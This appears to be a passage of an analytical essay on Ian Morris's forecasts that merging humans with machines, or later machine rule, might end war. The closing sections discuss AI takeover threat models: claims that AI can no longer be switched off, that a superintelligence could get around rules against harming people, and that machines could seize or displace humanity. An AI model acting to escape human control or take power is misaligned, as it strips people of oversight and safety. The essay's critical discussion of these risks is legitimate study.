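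The idea that superior technology brings decisive victory has held up worst. The clearest case against it is the 2026 war with Iran, which McCoy uses as an example of the limits of American military power. Gartzke's distinction between conquest and coercion suggests one reason for those limits. Conquest means taking something directly, as the American-led coalition did when it drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991, while coercion means making another government change its policy. Better targeting helps much more with conquest than with coercion, because however accurate the bombs are, the other government still has to decide to comply.

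Morris's own lecture on irregular warfare supports the same conclusion. The Han emperors of China built huge cavalry armies to seize the nomads' water holes and won great victories, but the campaigns cost so much that the taxes to fund them caused unrest. The emperors found it cheaper to pay the nomads not to raid. Morris argues that armies designed to fight their equals become rigid and predictable, which gives poorer opponents an opening. Cheap drones may widen that opening. Morris expected robotic weapons to belong to wealthy countries, but a poor country can acquire a drone with an onboard minicomputer far more easily than a modern air force.

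## How merging humans and machines was supposed to end war

The hopeful part of Morris's forecast grew out of his earlier book *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), in which he asked why Western countries came to dominate the world and how long their dominance would last.

### From 900 points to 5,000

Morris built an index of social development to compare East and West over thousands of years. He defines social development as how well a society gets what it wants from the world, and scores it by combining energy use, the size of the largest city, information technology and military power. By 2000 the West had about 900 points. Morris projected both scores forward at their twentieth-century growth rates, and they met in 2103 at about 5,000 points. He joked to Wiblin and Harris that this was a great prediction because it was precise and he would be dead before anyone could check it.

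Morris had wanted only the date, but the height of the lines surprised him more. A rise of some 4,100 points in a century is about four and a half times the increase since the last ice age. In *Your children will live to see man merge with machines* (2010), a newspaper article, he wrote that this would mean cities of 140 million people and armies with five times today's destructive power. He later decided that multiplying everything was the wrong way to picture the change. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that hunter-gatherers could not have made their economy thirty times bigger by hunting more. They had to become farmers, which destroyed their way of life, and he expected the coming change to alter what it means to be human.

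Morris has described the projection as linear, but it assumes compound growth of about 1.7 percent a year. Another 900 points, as many as the index has gained in all of history so far, would bring it only to 1,800. Compound growth can also reach a limit. *Reason*'s reviewer points out that all the earlier peaks on the index were at about the same level, and attributes this to limits on food and land. Morris agrees that Rome grew about as far as a farming economy could, and that only fossil fuels took later societies further. Because the trend is measured mostly after the switch to fossil fuels, it cannot show whether growth will reach another limit.

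Morris concluded that the century would probably end in one of two ways. One is the Singularity, the point at which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life beyond recognition. The other is Nightfall, the collapse of civilization, which he named after an Isaac Asimov story about a planet whose people periodically burn everything down. He thinks nuclear war is the most likely cause of a collapse. He told Wiblin and Harris that every major shift of wealth and power in the past came with massive violence, and that another is now under way from West to East. Earlier collapses were local, so other regions could carry on, but a global collapse would leave no region outside it to start the recovery.

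Morris rules out a future that resembles the present with better gadgets. In 2023 Wiblin put to him the case that innovation may slow down, because each improvement in computer chips takes more researchers than the last and birth rates are falling. Morris replied that existing computers already multiply what each researcher can do. A world that stopped innovating would still change, because it would go on burning fossil fuels and would still have its nuclear weapons. This is a good argument that the world won't stand still for a century, but a weaker one for the Singularity, because people could replace fossil fuels and dismantle warheads without changing anyone's brain.

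### The Pax Technologica

Morris took much of his picture of the Singularity from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who describes it in Edge's *The Singularity* as a merger of human and machine intelligence. According to a book review quoted in Patheos' *We'll be a cell of a greater organism* (2011), *Why the West Rules* gave 2045 as the date. The merged being would be as far ahead of *Homo sapiens* as a person is ahead of their own cells.

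Morris added an evolutionary argument. In *The Next Giant Step for Humans* (2011), an excerpt from the end of the book, he notes that the drying of East Africa's forests about 1.8 million years ago apparently favoured apes with bigger brains. He suggests that this century's environmental crises might similarly favour "brains that merge man and machine". In the next paragraph, however, he imagines historians in 2103 looking back on a shift from carbon-based to silicon-based intelligence. A merger would keep people in the new being, but a shift to silicon might leave them out, and Morris does not choose between these outcomes in the excerpt.

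According to Jablow's review, Morris speculates in *War!* that chemical, genetic or electronic changes to the brain may produce post-humans. A Pax Technologica, or peace kept by technology, could then replace the Pax Americana, which would have to last until the technology was ready. Jablow thought Morris managed to say this "without sounding totally loony", but had moved from evidence to "sheer speculation".

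Morris did offer some evidence. In a passage evidently from *War!*, which the hostile blog post CanSpeccy's *Dumb Ideas From Academia, No. 23* (2015) quotes, he says that nobody can predict the details but that laboratories keep moving toward "the computerization of everything". His examples come from brain-to-brain interfacing, which he glosses as telepathy over the internet. The experiments of those years were very simple:

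- Researchers linked the brains of two rats so that one picked up what the other had learned, as IEET, a technology think tank, describes.
- In 2013 Rajesh Rao of the University of Washington imagined moving his hand while playing a video game. Electrodes on his cap picked up the signal, the internet carried it across the campus, and his colleague Andrea Stocco's right index finger moved, according to CGTN's *Tech gurus race to realize telepathy*.
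- In a 2015 experiment at the same university, a volunteer answered questions by looking at one of two targets, as Air & Space Magazine's *Why Brain-to-Brain Communication Is No Longer Unthinkable* recounts. Each such answer carries at most one bit of information.

These experiments show that a signal can pass from one brain to another without speech or movement, but they are far from joining two minds. In the World Economic Forum's *Could mind-reading become a reality?* (2015), a researcher named Haynes said that exchanging complex thoughts between brains was "clearly" science fiction.

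Kurzweil's dates are not much help either. He predicted in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that this doesn't seem to have happened. The missed date is a reason to be careful with a timetable borrowed from him, though a wrong prediction about ageing does not refute a forecast about brains.

### Why would merged minds stop fighting?

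Morris argues that people evolved to use force when they gain from it, and that strong governments reduced violence by making people lose more than they gain by using it. He told 80,000 Hours that new technology could reduce violence further by leaving fewer things worth taking by force and by making power so unequal that fighting would be pointless. The step from merger to peace is an inference. If people joined what Morris called "one giant thinking organism", none of them would gain by robbing another, because the same being would gain and lose.

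The payoffs in Pinker's Pacifist's Dilemma give a rough idea of how closely minds would have to join. Suppose each side feels some fraction of the other's gains and losses as its own. If one side attacks a peaceful neighbour, the attacker gains 10 points and the neighbour loses 100, while peace gives both of them 5. Peace with a peaceful neighbour becomes the better choice once that fraction reaches just under a twentieth. If the neighbour is attacking, however, staying peaceful is better only when the fraction is above five-sixths. On these invented numbers, a slight connection could preserve an existing peace, but stopping a fight would take a nearly complete merger.

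All this assumes that the connection makes people care about each other, but the early experiments did not have that effect. Rao's intention moved Stocco's finger, a form of control at least as useful to a tyrant as to a friend. CanSpeccy predicts that intelligence agencies will tap people's thoughts. It also argues that language has let people put their thoughts into each other's heads for about a hundred thousand years. People who share a language still fight civil wars, so better communication alone would not be enough to end war.

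Even a perfect merger would bring peace only among the people who joined it. Two merged populations could be orderly inside but still threaten each other, like two Leviathans in Morris's history. War would end altogether only if the merger included everyone or some stronger power kept the peace between the merged groups.

### The dangers on the way

A merger is unlikely to reach everyone at once. In 2015 Stanford News' *Humanity is turning into a 'different kind of animal,' Stanford historian says* reported Morris's view that enhanced "post-humans" might be as different from us as we are from Neanderthals. The Neanderthals died out, so the comparison is not reassuring for anyone who merges late or not at all.

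Governments would anticipate this. *The Singleton Paradox*, published by the US Marine Corps University, considers a single AI that makes decisions for a whole society. Such a system might end war or start a catastrophic one between those who have it and those still trying to build it. The same could happen with merged minds. A declining power would again have a motive to attack early, and that motive would be strongest if the technology was expected to end the contest for good.

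An agreement to hold back would be hard to keep. Morris told Wiblin and Harris that a ban on robot weapons would fail because the countries that obeyed it would lose. Wiblin replied that the strongest countries can sometimes suppress a weapon that would help weaker ones, as they may have done with chemical and biological weapons. Morris answered that it is often unclear who will benefit from a new weapon, and that nuclear bombs, which only the United States had at first, eventually reached North Korea. Brain technology would probably be harder to ban than these weapons, because the same implant could treat paralysis and improve a soldier.

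Publishers Weekly complained in its review of *War!* that Morris was overconfident about computerization and left out "the human variable". The complaint applies best to the transition before the merger was complete, when people would still be making the decisions while the balance of power changed faster than ever.

The blogger Rick Searle goes further in *What makes war between the US and China or Russia inevitable?*, a post on his site Utopia or Dystopia. He reads Morris as wanting the United States to bring about the Singularity through war, and says that people who argue this way discount the danger of a nuclear exchange. This is unfair to Morris, who told Wiblin and Harris that nuclear war was the biggest worry. But Searle is right that the plan involves a long wait under nuclear threat. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in forty years would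 be about 33 percent.

Morris used to sound more certain about how to end war. In the slides for his 2016 lecture, he called it "great news" that we know why violence declined and how to make the trend continue. By 2023 he was telling a story about a turkey that expects every day to be like the last, until the farmer kills it at Thanksgiving. He used it to argue for studying long trends, the forces behind them and whatever might disrupt them. He said that machines might eventually prevent war, but that the big problem was "How do we get from here to there?"

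A falling rate of violent death is not enough to answer that question, because the governments that lowered it also acquired weapons that could reverse the decline in a day.

### From merger to machine rule

By 2023 Morris no longer expected the merger to happen as Kurzweil had described. Kurzweil hoped to scan human brains, upload them and join them into one gigantic intelligence, but Morris told 80,000 Hours that this was "not the way it appears to be going at the moment". His university colleagues had recently seen from ChatGPT how much machines could already do without uploaded human brains.

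Morris also questioned whether machines would want to merge. He objected to the word "artificial" because a conscious machine would think of itself just as itself. He thought it might not care to share its existence with people, and said its main goal was unlikely to be making Ray Kurzweil live forever. He compared the gap in understanding between such a machine and people to the one between him and his horses, which grasp some of what he wants but little of the rest of his life.

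Wiblin thought that a merged intelligence could prevail only if governments everywhere suppressed purely machine intelligence. He said that people trying to design a flying machine in the nineteenth century might have expected to combine birds with machinery, but a bird adds nothing to an aeroplane and would only constrain its design. A human brain would limit a machine in the same way, because it cannot improve with each new generation of chips. Morris agreed, saying that nobody can scale up a sparrow into a 747 and that the early chess programs succeeded by running through huge numbers of moves instead of thinking like a person.

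Chess also suggests that a partnership between humans and machines might not last long. Wiblin said that for a few years a person and a computer together played better than either alone, but then the person began adding only mistakes. *Future Technology* raises a similar worry, citing Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who likened someone hoping to merge with a suddenly arriving AI to a hitchhiker trying to thumb a lift from a speeding intercity train.

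Morris's peace requires merged minds to be the strongest force in the world, and the aeroplane analogy gives a good reason to doubt that they would be. People may still connect their brains to computers for medical reasons, or to keep up with each other.

Progress in brain implants and AI supports the same conclusion. In 2023 a Stanford team reported that an implant had let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. This is a great improvement on moving one finger, but the implant carries words from a brain to a computer and does not join two minds. The same year, Wiblin estimated that GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT, could sometimes do in a second, for a cent, work that had taken a person half an hour and cost $10. AI systems have since become far more capable, still without any connection to a human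 brain.

Looking back on *War!* in 2023, Morris said he had sensed a world coming in which machines' intentions would matter more than people's, and machines would not allow wars that were against their interests. Merger was supposed to bring peace by leaving people no separate interests to fight over. Under machine rule, they would still have quarrels but be too weak to settle them by force. This kind of peace is closer to Morris's account of the past, with the machine as a new Leviathan, but it depends entirely on what the machine wants.

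Morris doubts that people will be able to decide that. He says that we can no longer simply switch AI off, and that Neanderthals probably could not conceive of the threat from *Homo sapiens*, let alone organize against it. He is also sceptical of building in a rule against harming humans, because a superintelligence could probably find a way around it. An important difference is that Neanderthals, unlike AI developers, did not design their successors or choose which ones to copy. Morris grants that people have some influence over how machines evolve, but considers it foolish to think that they are the only influence.

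### Would the machines use force?

Although Morris had given up on control, he told 80,000 Hours that he did not think machines would be hunting people through the ruins of their cities. He repeatedly acknowledged that he might be too optimistic. Ross (2014), an early reviewer writing in *On War*, warned that robots might choose to eliminate humanity.

His main reason is that people and machines would have little to fight about. Machines do not need food and may not want land. They do need energy, but he expects a superintelligence to find sources so large that human consumption becomes trivial. He says most human violence is over reputation and sexual competition, which matter to us because of how we evolved. The one exception he sees is that machines might use force if they thought people were about to destroy the equipment they depend on.

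Wiblin offered two arguments against this. In countries that live off oil, he said, rulers can get rich by using an army to control the wells, so they have less need to keep the population productive or content. Once machines do all the useful work, everyone might be in the same position as those populations. His second argument was that European settlers took North America with far better weapons than the people already living there had, and their descendants built a fairly peaceful country on that land. Machines that wanted the world arranged differently could likewise take it over at little risk to themselves and be peaceful afterwards.

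Morris replied by asking whether machines would want land at all, and said he found it hard to think what else they would compete with people for. He also argued that a superintelligence would be so powerful that people fighting it would make no more sense than an individual fighting a modern state. This second argument does not answer Wiblin's question of why the machines would not attack people, because it only explains why people would not attack them.

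Morris's theory supports Wiblin on that question. Rulers protected their subjects because they wanted taxes and soldiers from them. A machine that needs neither would lack the motive that made earlier Leviathans useful to the people under them. It may have no motive to harm people either, but Wiblin's argument requires only that it conflict with them over how to use the world and be able to win easily. Wiblin was still fairly optimistic, because he hoped that developers could give machines an aversion to violence or preferences similar to ours, and that the universe would have enough energy to share.

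Machines could also displace people without violence, in which case the rate of violent death could keep falling even as humanity died out. Morris described how the number of horses grew enormously after people domesticated them, then fell by more than 90 percent in the twentieth century, when engines made them redundant. He suggested that people might end up like the horses, living in a corner of the world that the machines have little reason to disturb. He also said that if the past is any guide, humanity in its present form is likely to be extinct quite soon.
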